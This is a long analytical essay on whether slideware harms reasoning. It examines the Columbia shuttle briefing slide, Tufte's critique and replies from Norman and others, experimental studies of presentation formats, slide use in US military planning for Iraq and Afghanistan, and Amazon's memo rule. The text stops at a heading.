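The engineers had wanted photographs of the wing from military satellites or ground stations, and staff at NASA and United Space Alliance had made three separate requests for them. On 22 January, Ham asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and NASA cancelled its request to the Defense Department 90 minutes after making it. The team did not present its slides until 24 January, so the slides cannot have caused the refusal.

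Managers had also received plenty of reassurance before then. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without destroying one, and a review before the previous mission had accepted the risk. On 21 January, Calvin Schomburg, whom managers regarded as the expert on tiles, e-mailed colleagues that the strike should not be a problem. At a meeting that day, Ham said there was not much anyone could do about the damage during the flight. On 23 January, a flight director told the crew there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

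The engineers kept their worries among themselves. Rodney Rocha, who led the team for NASA, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal of images wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass his managers. On 23 January, the team decided against adding a slide to ask for images again, though that slide was probably the most likely to change the managers' minds, if any could have.

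The team briefed McCormack at 7 a.m. on 24 January. They had cut the briefing to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. The engineers stressed aloud that they did not know where the foam had hit, and that they were using Crater on a piece hundreds of times larger than those in its database. They still concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight.

An hour later, McCormack summarised the briefing for the Mission Management Team in three minutes without the slides, so the managers did not see the six levels of bullets. He told them that there could be significant tile damage but no burn-through, and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact. He named Crater as the official tool for the job but did not say how far outside its limits the engineers had used it, a figure that had been hard to find on the slide.

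Ham then asked whether "no burn-through" meant that they would only have to replace some tiles after landing, and McCormack agreed. About 25 minutes earlier, participants in the same meeting had learned that the crew had been told not to worry. The board noted the meeting leader's "rush" to conclude that there was no safety issue. It also reported that engineers at two NASA centres had described their concerns in e-mails that never reached the Mission Management Team.

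The slide was also about the wrong part of the wing. The board found that the fatal hole was in the carbon panels at the front, while Tufte's notes blame damage to the tiles for the loss of Columbia. The engineers had assessed the panels with a different equation, based on tests with ice. It predicted that ice would get through at angles above 15 degrees, and one possible path for the foam ended at a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam would not get through because it is less dense than ice, though some were uneasy about this. Even a clear slide about Crater and tiles would not have corrected that mistake, but it could have strengthened the case for photographs, which might have shown the hole.

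Even then, the crew might not have survived. At the board's request, NASA studied whether a second shuttle, Atlantis, could have rescued them. The board concluded that a rescue might have been possible if managers had been certain of catastrophic damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January. NASA also considered a repair in orbit but rated it high risk.

The slide may still have had some effect. According to the board, McCormack came away thinking the analysis was rigorous and quantitative, and the headings and bullets drew attention to what managers already believed. His summary led to the official conclusion that there was no safety issue. When the Defense Department's help came up again on 29 January, a senior NASA official would accept it only as a low priority because of that conclusion. A clearer slide might have worried McCormack more, and he might then have got the pictures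 taken. But he had also heard the engineers' warnings in person, and we cannot tell how much of his confidence came from the slide.

The board wrote that "complex systems almost always fail in complex ways" and warned that inquiries too often blame the last step. Blaming the slide has the same problem, since it singles out one late step. In the board's view, NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Budget cuts, schedule pressure and years of harmless foam strikes had all made managers less alert to the danger.

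### Did the engineers think the number mattered?

Don Norman, who wrote *The Design of Everyday Things*, objected to Tufte's reading of the slide. He told Atkinson, in *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint*, that the engineers buried the point because they did not think it was important. In his view, they were wrong, but the slide accurately showed what they believed, and the real fault was in their analysis of the tests. He added that blame is easier to find in hindsight. Bob Horn, another of the five experts, defended hierarchies in general but agreed with Tufte that this one was confusing.

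If the slide format was to blame, the engineers should have given the number more prominence when they spoke or wrote in sentences. Norman's view implies that they would have given it little space in any format. The inquiry's record contains some evidence for each view.

The briefing on 24 January supports Tufte. The engineers stressed the size of the foam aloud, although it was on the bottom line of their slide. They evidently thought it was worth mentioning, and speaking let them give it more weight than the slide did.

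An e-mail that Rocha sent on 26 January supports Norman. By then, the team had finished the last part of its analysis, on a possible hit near the landing gear door, and Rocha felt more comfortable after discussing it with Boeing's engineers. He told his managers in full paragraphs that there was no danger to the flight, and listed Crater among the methods. The e-mail is the closest thing in the record to a prose version of the slide, and it does not mention that the foam was far larger than anything in Crater's tests. Rocha may have left this out because some of his readers had been at the briefing, but others had not.

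The next day, a manager asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they agreed that there was no safety issue. They all did, though most of the engineers involved still wanted photographs. They seem to have known that the foam's size made the analysis uncertain without accepting that it also made the conclusion unreliable. This is closer to Norman's reading, but it does not explain why the uncertainty did not make them doubt the conclusion.

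Drafts of the slide and any presenters' notes would help show whether the format was to blame. If an early draft had the comparison of volumes at the top and someone moved it down to fit a template, that would suggest it was. Tufte (2005) says in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* that Boeing's engineers made the slides in two or three days, so there may have been few drafts.

Researchers could test the question more directly by giving engineers the same test results, disguised so that nobody recognises Columbia, and asking them to rate how much the difference in size matters. Half would then write a slide and half a one-page report. If engineers who rate the difference as crucial still put it where readers could easily miss it on slides but not in reports, Tufte is right about the format. If where they put it depends only on their rating, Norman is right.

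The researchers should ask for the rating again after the engineers have written the report or slide. Norman assumes the engineers had formed their opinion before they opened PowerPoint, but the complaint about 3M's plans was that people who write lists never have to work out how their points are connected. If writing the report makes engineers take the difference in size more seriously and writing the slide does not, then Tufte and Norman are each partly right. In that case, the Columbia engineers would have put the number last because they thought it was minor, and they would have thought so partly because nothing had made them write the sentence connecting it to Crater.

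## Tufte's case against slideware, its critics and the experiments

Tufte's notes on the Boeing slide were part of a wider attack on slideware, or presentation software. He published it as a booklet, *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*, in May 2003, expanded it that September and revised it for a second edition in 2006. He argued that PowerPoint's templates usually weaken verbal reasoning and almost always corrupt statistical analysis.

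Others had complained before Tufte. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster, wrote of the "little goddamn bullets" in NASA's briefing books and slides. In *A Heuristic for Reasoning about PowerPoint Deck Design*, David Farkas, a professor of technical communication, summarizes Ian Parker's 2001 *New Yorker* essay as arguing that PowerPoint "edits" thought by leading people to simplify their ideas. Farkas considers PowerPoint beneficial and finds much of the criticism, including Tufte's, casually argued.

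Tufte's booklet makes several complaints at once, and a good answer to one of them can leave the others standing.

### How little fits on a slide

Tufte counted about 250 characters per slide on 1,460 text slides from 189 reports, while the bestselling books he sampled had 2,500 to 13,600 per page. He also found that a typical graph in 28 textbooks on PowerPoint showed 12 numbers, compared with 120 in the *New York Times*. When a reader objected that his figures for news websites depended on browser settings, Tufte replied that slides held only about a fifth as much text as the sites did, even with the browser set to large type.

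Tufte argues that slides have so little room that presenters fall back on short phrases, which lead to slogans and overgeneralisation. His example is a statistics course slide on correlation and causation that he calls seriously incomplete. One of the corrections he suggests is "Correlation is not causation but it sure is a hint." That sentence has about 50 characters and would fit on his average slide nearly five times. Presenters may be tempted to cut a qualification to save space, but they rarely have to. Words that link a claim to its reason, such as "because", also take up little room.

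Don Norman, who defended the Columbia slide as an accurate record of what the engineers believed, also argues in *In Defense of PowerPoint* that Tufte confuses listeners with readers. A listener can't stop to study a dense slide, because the speaker will have moved on. Norman therefore wants speakers to prepare private notes, slides that illustrate the main points, and a handout with the data. He discloses in the essay that Microsoft was one of his clients. He also told Atkinson, in *PowerPoint Usability*, that bullet points and outlines "are not bad ideas", and that the problem is speakers reading them aloud. Jean-luc Doumont, who teaches engineers to communicate, likewise objected that slides and documents serve different purposes.

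The two sides agree more about handouts than their tone suggests. Norman is appalled that Tufte would use a table of 1,855 numbers from a 1662 study of deaths in London in a talk, but Tufte wanted the speaker to give everyone a printed copy. Tufte recommends paper handouts for most text and data, and would use PowerPoint mainly to project pictures.

Tufte's critics have a weaker defence of decks, or sets of slides, that people circulate and read as documents. Robert Gaskins, who helped create PowerPoint, complained that many people in business "have given up writing the documents" and produce only the presentation. Farkas accepts that a deck shouldn't replace a full document, but says this is no reason to avoid slides in a talk. He adds that presenters who try to make one deck do both jobs end up with wordy slides that spoil the talk and probably make a poor record too. Norman's defence of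 brief slides depends on a speaker who fills in the reasoning, so it doesn't apply when someone reads the deck later without one.

### Hierarchies that are too deep or too flat

Every text slide in Boeing's reports on the foam strike had four to six levels of bullets. Tufte thought this was far more structure than a simple engineering problem needed. He also found it suspicious that each hierarchy fitted exactly on one slide.

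For comparison, Tufte looked at several hundred e-mails in which NASA engineers discussed the same danger. About 90% used only sentences and paragraphs, and the rest used lists with two or three levels. This is one of his better comparisons, because the subject and the organisation were the same. It shows that engineers didn't need six levels to discuss the problem, but not that they reasoned better without them. The lead engineer's reassuring e-mail, also written in paragraphs, left out the size of the foam.

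Defenders of slides mostly accept this complaint. Farkas lists Doumont and Atkinson alongside Tufte among those who think deep hierarchies burden an audience with unnecessary levels.

In a talk at Microsoft, *How PowerPoint Adversely Mediates Thought and Possible Remedies*, Farkas described nearly the opposite fault. Slideware divides content into slides, and almost every default layout gives each slide a title, so minor points tend to move up the hierarchy. For example, a manager might have three explanations for falling sales and need a separate slide for the evidence behind the third. That slide gets a title as large as the others, so the evidence looks like a fourth explanation.

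A single deck can have both faults, with too many levels on each slide and no visible relation between slides. Farkas thinks flattened hierarchies also encourage presenters to avoid careful distinctions in their own thinking. He therefore concedes much of the case against slides, because this problem affects what writers work out as well as what audiences see. But he expects better deck design and software changes to fix it.

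### One slide at a time

Tufte argues that slides make comparison difficult because an audience sees each one once, for as long as the speaker chooses, and cannot look back at an earlier claim as readers of a printed page can. He calculated that a small newspaper weather table would take up 31 slides under one set of guidelines for PowerPoint tables.

Some presenters cite George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven" to justify limiting a slide to about seven items. Tufte points out that Miller was reviewing experiments in which people memorised unrelated pieces of information. The paper contains no rule about presentations, and Miller advised putting information into a context that makes it easier to remember.

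This complaint matters for catching errors. If a speaker states an assumption on slide 4 and relies on a changed version of it on slide 19, a listener has to remember the original wording to notice the change. But a speech without slides presents the same difficulty. Norman observes that listeners who stop to think through an implication may miss what the speaker says next. A slide at least keeps one claim in view while the speaker discusses it.

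Farkas accepts that slides can give a talk a stop-and-go rhythm, and that presenters are reluctant to skip a slide, even when the audience already knows the material. He thinks skilled presenters can overcome both problems. In the early 1990s, he often presented from a Word document instead of slides, scrolling through long lists at his own pace.

### Templates and the sales pitch

PowerPoint's marketing promised to cure nerves and help speakers get organised, and said the AutoContent Wizard would help "figure out what you want to say". Tufte thought this showed that the program serves presenters at the expense of their audiences, and that its style turns every subject into a sales pitch. In the online discussion *New edition of "The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint"* (2003), he wrote that his essay was also about the "intellectual and moral failures of the pitch culture".

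Tufte opens the booklet with one of Louis Gerstner's first meetings as head of IBM. A manager had reached his second transparency when Gerstner switched off the projector and said, "Let's just talk about your business." The manager was using an overhead projector, so PowerPoint was not to blame. Farkas draws a different lesson from the story. He argues that the occasion called for a discussion, so even a well-designed presentation would have been the wrong choice.

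Tufte estimates that templates improve 10% or 20% of presentations by organising otherwise hopeless speakers, but do "detectable intellectual damage" to 80%. Most of the harm would therefore fall on people who could have put together a reasonable talk by themselves. The percentages look like guesses, because Tufte measured how much text and data slides contain but did not compare the reasoning in a sample of talks with and without a template.

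Tufte also writes that bullet lists may look to "the naive" like hard-headed, organised thought, and that speakers who rely on PowerPoint's style are probably using it to "mask their lousy content". His booklet has a great deal of evidence about slides but almost none about what audiences notice.

### Whether the software is only a tool

Tufte's critics blame presenters, rather than PowerPoint, for bad presentations. Norman recalls sitting through dull talks by officials and military contractors long before personal computers existed. Karl Keller, who wrote a reply to Tufte with Barbara Shwom, made much the same argument about the Columbia slide.

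In a postscript to the September 2003 printing, Tufte agrees that presenters are responsible for bad presentations. But he argues that some tools are better than others, and that PowerPoint makes it easy to produce something lightweight. If the software were not at fault, nearly all its users would have to be lightweights and nearly all users of other methods would not, which he thinks is absurd.

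Tufte leaves out another possibility: people use slides and articles for different purposes. A scientist may write a dense article for *Nature* and then make twelve sparse slides for a ten-minute talk about it. We can learn little from comparing the two about how using PowerPoint affected the scientist's thinking.

Tufte partly answers this by also comparing formats with the content held constant. For instance, he put the same cancer data into a table and into PowerPoint's chart templates. The charts came out much worse, but he chose and judged them himself. To find out how slideware affects ordinary presenters, researchers have to assign them at random to use it or not, so that the two groups don't differ in other ways.

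### PowerPoint, Prezi and speech

In *Does a presentation's medium affect its message?*, Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn (2017) reviewed the earlier research and found no study that controlled for which presenters chose to use slides. In 82% of the studies, the researchers had investigated their own teaching or students.

To the extent that those studies are reliable, students usually preferred PowerPoint to traditional teaching but didn't usually learn more from it. Of 28 comparisons that measured performance, 17 found no difference, nine favoured PowerPoint and two favoured traditional teaching. Of 26 that asked students for their opinions, 21 found that they preferred PowerPoint.

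Moulton and colleagues then ran their own experiments, based on a real business case. They randomly assigned participants to prepare a PowerPoint presentation, a speech without slides, or a presentation in Prezi, which puts everything on one large canvas and zooms from part to part. Other participants played the company's executives. Across two experiments, audiences rated PowerPoint about as highly as speech, and Prezi above both. Audiences' memory and understanding of the case did not differ between formats, though there was some evidence that their conclusions did.

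This result counts against Tufte's 80% figure. If PowerPoint spoiled most talks in ways that audiences could detect, they should have rated those talks lower than talks without slides. The result is weaker evidence if slides also hide the damage, because a presenter could have argued less carefully in PowerPoint and still received the same ratings. To rule this out, researchers could transcribe the talks and have experts judge the arguments without knowing which format each presenter had used.

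The result is also about PowerPoint in general. PowerPoint allows slides without bullets, so comparing it with speech cannot measure how much harm bullets do.

### Slides that persuade

Moulton and colleagues summarise two experiments that bear more directly on whether a format makes content seem better than it is. Guadagno, Sundie, Hardison and Cialdini gave undergraduates statistics about a football player and asked how good his prospects were. PolicyViz's *Research Reveals PowerPoint Is Not to Blame* (2019) describes him as a fictional high-school player whom participants rated from 1 to 7. Some saw the figures in print, some saw printed graphs, and some clicked through animated PowerPoint slides.

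The statistics were the same, but people who saw the animated slides tended to rate the player more highly. There was some evidence that the effect was larger among people who knew little about football. The researchers suggest that an audience that can't judge the content may judge the format instead. The result supports the idea that presentation makes work look better, although the slides contained animated graphs rather than bullets. The player was invented, so there was no correct rating and a higher one was not necessarily a mistake.

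Park and Feigenson showed mock jurors videos of lawyers arguing a liability case, with or without PowerPoint. Slides made the lawyers on both sides more persuasive. Jurors also thought lawyers who used slides were more competent, more credible and better prepared, and remembered more details of what they said. Slides therefore helped whichever side had the weaker case, though jurors may still have been able to tell which case was weaker.

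Neither experiment used more than two PowerPoint presentations, and people who expected slides to help had made them. Other slides might have persuaded nobody.

### A strategy as a list and as a picture

Kernbach, Eppler and Bresciani (2015) tested bullet points directly in *The Use of Visualization in the Communication of Business Strategies*. They showed 76 managers in an executive MBA class in Switzerland a seven-minute presentation of the strategy of a car manufacturer's financial services branch. The managers were on average 35 years old and had 11 years' work experience.

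The researchers had reduced the strategy to 17 items: a main goal, three sub-goals with three elements each, three success factors and one barrier. A third of the managers saw the items as bulleted lists on two slides. Another third saw them on a picture that served as a metaphor for the strategy, and the rest saw them on a diagram arranged by time. All three groups saw the same wording and heard the same talk from the same presenter. The managers filled in a questionnaire straight afterwards and took a recall test an hour later.

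| Average score | Bulleted list | Visual metaphor | Time diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (1–5) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Agreement (1–5) | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Understanding (two questions) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Recall after an hour | 6.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Impression of the presenter (1–7) | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

Managers who saw the graphics scored higher on attention, agreement and recall than those who saw the list, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Kernbach and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding, but they compared the list with the two graphics combined. On that measure, one graphic scored above the list and the other, the metaphor, scored below it. The paper's overall test of understanding across the three groups gives F = 4.2, a result that would occur by chance about 2% of the time with 76 people.

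So the metaphor won more agreement than the list, and people who saw it apparently understood less. This would be worrying if understanding had been measured better, but the test was two multiple-choice questions, one of which managers could have answered without seeing the presentation. Kernbach and colleagues call this measure a major weakness and suggest that future studies look for an "illusion of understanding".

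The presenter's ratings don't fit well with the theory that bullets make thin work look thorough. The managers rated how well prepared, clear and credible he seemed, and he scored worst with the bulleted list. At least among these managers, pictures gave him more authority than bullets did. He was also their lecturer, which may have affected the scores, though probably by a similar amount in each group.

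The results give Tufte some support, because he recommends that business plans use annotated diagrams and sketches of causes. But the experiment did not test a version in connected prose. All three groups also heard the same spoken explanation, which could have supplied any link missing from the screen. A manager reading the deck without that explanation might have had more trouble.

The eye-tracking study *Rethinking PowerPoint Slide Design for Multimedia Learning* compared visual slides with "teleprompter" slides. Viewers' eyes stopped more often on the teleprompter slides, but the viewers enjoyed slides with images more, and the visual slides encouraged more reflective learning. Frequent stops may mean close reading or difficulty finding the point, so we can't tell from them whether anyone was checking the argument.

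### Sentences as headlines

Many slides have a topic for a title, such as "Foam test data", and bullets underneath. In the assertion-evidence format, the title is a full sentence that states the main point, such as "Tests on small pieces of foam cannot show how much damage this one did", and a picture or graph beneath it provides the evidence. *Breaking from PowerPoint's Defaults* says the format gives audiences a coherent idea of the main point and leaves them less to read.

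Joanna Garner and Michael Alley, who developed much of the evidence for the format, reported in 2013 that engineering students understood a talk better and had fewer misconceptions with these slides than with conventional ones. The format changes the headline, the amount of text and the pictures together, so the gain may not come from the sentence headline. Having misconceptions also means misunderstanding sound material, which is different from failing to notice a speaker's mistake.

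In 2016, Garner and Alley reported that the structure of slides can influence how well presenters understand their content. This finding is more relevant than any of the audience studies to the complaint about 3M's planners, who could write a list without deciding how its items were connected. A presenter who has to complete the sentence "Sales fell because…" must at least choose a cause, which the heading "Sales: key factors" doesn't require. But finding a graph that supports the claim may teach a presenter as much as writing the sentence does. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking some presenters to write sentence headlines above ordinary bullets.

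A sentence headline can also make a bad conclusion more prominent. The misleading title of the Boeing slide was already a full sentence.

### Which of Tufte's claims the experiments tested

| Claim | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases weaken an argument | Sentence headlines against topic headlines | The pictures and the amount of text changed too |
| Deep hierarchies confuse people | Bullets against graphics, by Kernbach and colleagues | Whether fewer levels, or prose, would have done better than the list |
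| Showing one slide at a time hinders comparison | Prezi's single canvas against PowerPoint, by Moulton and colleagues | Audiences preferred Prezi, apparently for its animation, and understood no more |
| PowerPoint damages most talks | Randomly assigned presenters, also by Moulton and colleagues | Whether the arguments were worse in ways that audiences missed |
| Slides mask poor content | The football player and the mock trial | Whether people overlooked a flaw or were only more favourable |

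None of these experiments seems to have given audiences a flawed argument and counted how many people noticed. The closest is a 2012 set of three studies on slide flaws. They found that slides often broke psychological principles of good design, to a similar extent in business and academic research. Viewers were not very good at recognising which slides broke a given rule, and when they did, they often couldn't explain what was wrong. But the studies looked at design faults, and a well-designed slide can still contain a false inference.

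Kernbach and colleagues already have most of what a proper test would need. They asked managers how far the sub-goals were in line with the main goal. They could add a sub-goal that works against the main goal, such as lending to riskier customers in a strategy meant to reduce risk, and ask managers which sub-goal doesn't fit and why. They would need a sound and a flawed version of the strategy in each format, including connected prose, and many more managers than the 25 or so who saw each format.

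## Slide briefings in the United States military

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who led the allied ground forces, could not get clear orders from his superior, General Tommy Franks. According to Thomas Ricks's book *Fiasco* (2006), McKiernan wanted to know what to do, how and why, but Franks passed on the slides he had already shown to Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary. McKiernan told Ricks this was frustrating because "nobody wants to plan against PowerPoint slides". Andrew Bacevich, a retired Army colonel, called replacing proper planning documents with slides "the height of recklessness".

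### 5,000 troops by December 2006

Battle and Blanton (2007) published some of those slides in *Top Secret Polo Step*. Central Command, Franks's headquarters, had prepared them for briefings in 2002. Battle and Blanton obtained them for the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

In a slide from an August 2002 briefing for President Bush and his National Security Council, planners estimated that only 5,000 American troops would still be in Iraq in December 2006, 45 months after the invasion. The blog post *US military 'planning'* reproduces the slide, which divides the period after the war into "Stabilization", "Recovery" and "Transition". These labels put the stages in order but don't explain why one should lead to the next.

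Elsewhere, the planners gave the length of the postwar phase as "unknown". Anyone putting the two estimates into one sentence would have had to write something like "Although we don't know how long the postwar phase will last, nearly all our troops will have left within 45 months", and readers would have expected a reason.

A separate set of slides, dated 15 August, lists "Key Planning Assumptions" that could have supplied the reason. One was that Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons and not fight. Another was that the State Department "will promote creation of a broad-based, credible provisional government" before the invasion. The missing argument may have been something like this:

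> We will need only 5,000 troops by December 2006 because Iraq will have a credible government from the start, and its army will stay in its garrisons during the invasion and then keep order for that government.

The argument's weaknesses are obvious when it is written out. The State Department only had to "promote" a government, but the troop estimate depends on a government actually forming. Soldiers who would not fight for Saddam Hussein might also not want to police the country for his successors. The argument also needs a second troop estimate in case no government forms. In fact, well over 100,000 American troops were still in Iraq in December 2006.

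It is harder to show that the slides kept anyone from seeing these weaknesses. In *After Saddam*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Bensahel, Oliker and colleagues found that senior policymakers throughout the government expected Iraqis to greet American forces as liberators, security to be stable and the ministries to keep working. People who believed this could just as easily have written it in a memo. Secrecy also limited how many people could object, since the planners themselves said that only "a very small group" was involved.

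The slides did not reassure everyone in the audience. According to Battle and Blanton's chronology, the White House received the August briefing well, but Colin Powell, the secretary of state and a former general, later phoned Franks to say he was worried about troop levels. He seems to have been concerned about the size of the whole force rather than the figure of 5,000.

The slides were not the final plan either. By the end of 2002, Rumsfeld had essentially accepted McKiernan's alternative, Cobra II, which called for a larger invasion force. The website of *War and Decision*, a memoir by Rumsfeld's policy chief Douglas Feith, describes Central Command's operational plans as so detailed that they matched individual cargo aircraft with containers of supplies. Feith has an interest in defending the planning, but this is a fair reply to the claim that the military went to war with only slides,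 though a cargo schedule doesn't show why 5,000 troops would be enough.

The detailed planning did not remove every contradiction either. In their history of the invasion, Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor point out that the United States went to war over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction but sent far too few troops to secure the hundreds of suspected weapons sites.

### What Hammes thought slides had replaced

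Hammes (2009), a retired Marine colonel, made the best-known attack from inside the services in *Dumb-dumb bullets*, where he called PowerPoint "actively hostile to thoughtful decision-making". He remembered staffs writing two- or three-page papers, which the decision-maker and the staff took home, read and slept on before meeting to discuss them. Now, he wrote, a decision-maker sits through 20 minutes of slides, has five minutes of discussion and is expected to decide.

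Hammes had several separate complaints about this change:

- Staffs spend their time on pictures, fonts and bullets instead of working out a coherent argument.
- Slides hold too much for the time available. With 20 items on a slide and a minute to show it, the audience has three seconds for each.
- Senior officers can fit more briefings into a day, so they take over decisions that their subordinates should be making.
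- Slides have replaced signed papers as the record of a decision, so nobody can later reconstruct who agreed to what, or why.

Only the first of these is mainly about how people reason when they write bullets. The second and third are largely about time, and a general handed a two-page paper on the way into the room would have some of the same trouble. Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, dealt with part of the problem by insisting on getting printed slides the night before a meeting.

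Hammes also noticed that some briefers put whole paragraphs on their slides. He conceded that this makes the briefer think more clearly, but said it does little to help the audience, who race to finish reading before the most senior person does.

Like Shaw and his co-authors, Hammes noticed that bullets make it easier to reach a compromise. But people later discover that they had agreed to different things.

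Hammes bases all this on his own experience. He does not compare samples of old papers and slide decks, or identify a decision that went wrong because of slides. He may also be remembering mainly the better papers.

Other officers gave similar testimony. Major Mike Sullivan, who advised an Iraqi battalion in 2004, said afterwards, "I thought I understood Iraq and the history because I had seen PowerPoint slides". His remark appears in *PowerPoint and Military Intelligence* (Rees, 2003), a long-running discussion on Tufte's website. It is an unusually direct account of feeling better informed by slides than he was, though a short book might have had the same effect.

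### Bulleted causes and the "spaghetti" diagram

In April 2010, Elisabeth Bumiller collected several military complaints about PowerPoint in her New York Times article *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is PowerPoint*. General James Mattis of the Marines had just told a conference, "PowerPoint makes us stupid". Brigadier General H. R. McMaster said it was dangerous because it could create "the illusion of understanding and the illusion of control". Bumiller also wrote that nobody was blaming the program for mistakes in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

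The article became famous for a diagram of the war in Afghanistan, a tangle of arrows between about a hundred factors. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces there, joked, "When we understand that slide, we'll have won the war." McMaster was less worried about diagrams like this than about rigid lists, such as a bulleted list of a conflict's causes, that ignore how political, economic and ethnic forces affect one another. If those connections are ignored, he said, war "becomes a targeting exercise".

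The diagram comes from *Dynamic Planning for COIN in Afghanistan* (2009), a briefing on counterinsurgency (COIN) by PA Consulting Group. The early slides divide the population into government supporters, insurgency supporters and neutral people. Later slides add factors that might move people between these groups, such as jobs, essential services and fear of attack. The full diagram also marks links where an effect takes a long time.

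One part of the briefing is easy to turn into the kind of list McMaster disliked:

> **Key factors in security**
>
> - Information
> - Targeted use of force
> - Psychological operations
> - Perceived security
> - Popular support

In the briefing, these items form a loop. Better information lets troops target insurgents more accurately. The troops publicise their successes, so people feel safer and more of them openly support the government. Those supporters provide more information. A commander who has only the list could concentrate on the second item, targeted force, and treat the others as separate jobs.

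Drawing the links also lets readers dispute them. According to a later slide, damage by government and coalition forces also affects how safe people feel. A strike that kills insurgents could therefore make the neighbours feel less safe, and the loop might have the opposite effect. Readers of the list would have no reason to connect those two items.

An arrow is still only a claim that one thing affects another, and the loop doesn't show how many people would change sides or whether the gain from a successful strike would outweigh the fear it caused. An audience also can't check a hundred factors at once. Jon Moynihan, the chairman of PA Consulting, replied to the mockery in a letter to *The Times* of London, *Afghan spaghetti* (Moynihan, 2010). He said that presenters were meant to reveal the chart slowly while describing each major element, and that newspapers had published it without this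 context. He agreed that people rely too much on bullet points.

His defence is reasonable, but like Norman's defence of brief slides, it depends on having a speaker to explain what is on the screen. Even so, the officers who laughed at the diagram in McChrystal's briefing room knew they hadn't understood it, which is arguably better than the false sense of understanding that McMaster feared officers would get from reading five bullets.

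### The Iraq conflict index

A Central Command slide that leaked in 2006 shows both the usefulness and the limits of a list. It covered "Indications and Warnings" of civil conflict in Iraq, listing 14 signs of trouble and using coloured shapes to mark each as routine, irregular, significant or critical. A bar underneath placed the country on a scale from peace to chaos.

In the discussion that Rees started, Tufte compared the slide with the sports pages, where tables show how each team has done over several periods. The slide had only a few short comparisons over time, so he suggested adding a small graph of the past year beside each sign. He also objected to the colours, such as the green dot for "routine" next to "unorganized spontaneous mass civil conflict", which presumably meant that there had been about as much conflict as usual. Another commenter could not tell whether a downward arrow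 next to "mass desertion" meant fewer desertions or a worsening situation.

A better scorecard would fix these faults. Tufte's more important point was that the list was "merely descriptive and thus preliminary to policy analysis". For example, it included both ineffectual police and sectarian attacks. People may have turned to militias because the police could not protect them, in which case more police might reduce the attacks. But if militiamen had joined the police, recruiting more police could increase them. That same week, the *Washington Post* reported on militia infiltration of the police, in an article listed in SourceWatch's *Operation Iraqi Freedom/External links*.

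Tufte acknowledged that the analysis might have been on other slides, since only one had leaked. He also said that any method could convey foolish analysis, though he thought PowerPoint hid it especially well.

This slide openly stated the main fact, that violence was at an all-time high and spreading. Tufte took the leak as a sign of how far the government's private assessments differed from its public ones. According to *Fighting a War We Don't Control*, Central Command responded by threatening to prosecute whoever had leaked the slide.

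### Why officers keep using slides

Captain Crispin Burke, an Army operations officer, answered Hammes in Small Wars Journal's *The TX Hammes PowerPoint Challenge (Essay Contest)* (2009). Burke agreed that slides can put style ahead of substance and that bullets oversimplify. But he pointed out that slides had replaced campaign maps with clear plastic overlays, and that staffs can send them out quickly. When many units need to know where everyone is, a shared map is more useful than an essay. General David Petraeus, who found some briefings "just agony", also liked slides for maps and statistics that show trends.

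Hammes thought slides suited teaching, background briefings and urgent decisions in an operation that most of the people present already understood. He objected to using them for complex decisions that would take months to carry out.

Slides can also present a connected story. Captain Travis Patriquin's "How to Win the War in Al Anbar" used stick figures to explain how American troops could win over local tribes in western Iraq. Two officers involved in that campaign later wrote that the deck captured their approach perfectly, though they were colleagues who already agreed with him. The deck did at least give a reason why the plan should work.

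Officers could mislead each other long before PowerPoint. One contributor to the discussion on Tufte's website recalled a story from Neil Sheehan's biography of John Paul Vann, an American adviser in Vietnam. Vann sent his superiors a map of his district, and they returned it because too few areas were coloured as friendly, a problem that no change of format would have fixed.

These defences are weakest against McKiernan's complaint. Slides that quickly give everyone a common picture are useful alongside an order, but he had received them "in lieu of an order".

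### Attempts to cut back

Criticism from senior officers did little to reduce the number of briefings. In 2010, McChrystal still got two PowerPoint briefings a day in Kabul and three more each week, and Mattis said a third of his briefings used the program.

Strategic Command tried replacing slides with a website. Steve Roach, who worked on it, said in the same online discussion that staff posted events as text, and that the site marked which entries each user had read. A general could log in and go through the new ones with a briefer. The site's chief architect wanted to get rid of PowerPoint briefings, but users could still attach them to their entries.

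An Army colonel in Afghanistan lost his post in 2010 after publicly complaining about endless changes to slides, though apparently for going public rather than for criticising PowerPoint. *PowerPoint* (2012), in Armed Forces Journal, proposed better slides but admitted that the program was so well established that it was unclear whether anything could be done. Richard Russell's call for a ban in military education drew a reply in Small Wars Journal that PowerPoint was only a symptom of a deeper problem.

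McMaster banned PowerPoint presentations in 2005 while leading the operation to secure the Iraqi city of Tal Afar, and the operation succeeded. His account is the closest of these to an experiment, since the rest are officers' testimony and documents with no comparison group. But a commander willing to ban slides probably ran his staff differently in other ways. To learn what the ban contributed, researchers would need the decisions of a similar unit that kept its slides, along with the papers or conversations that McMaster's staff used instead.

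## Amazon's written memos in place of slides

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, banned slides the year before McMaster did. On 9 June 2004, he e-mailed his senior managers, a group called the S-Team, under the subject line "No powerpoint presentations from now on at steam". He wanted narrative memos instead, written in full sentences and paragraphs, which everyone would read before discussing a decision.

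Business Insider's *A 2004 email from Jeff Bezos explains why Powerpoint presentations aren't allowed* reproduces the email. Bezos wrote that a four-page memo is harder to write than a 20-page PowerPoint because the memo's structure forces the author to work out what matters most and how things are related. He thought slides "give permission to gloss over ideas" and that a bulleted list in Word would be "just as bad". Shaw and his co-authors had made nearly the same complaint about 3M's plans six years earlier.

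### How Tufte's essay reached Amazon

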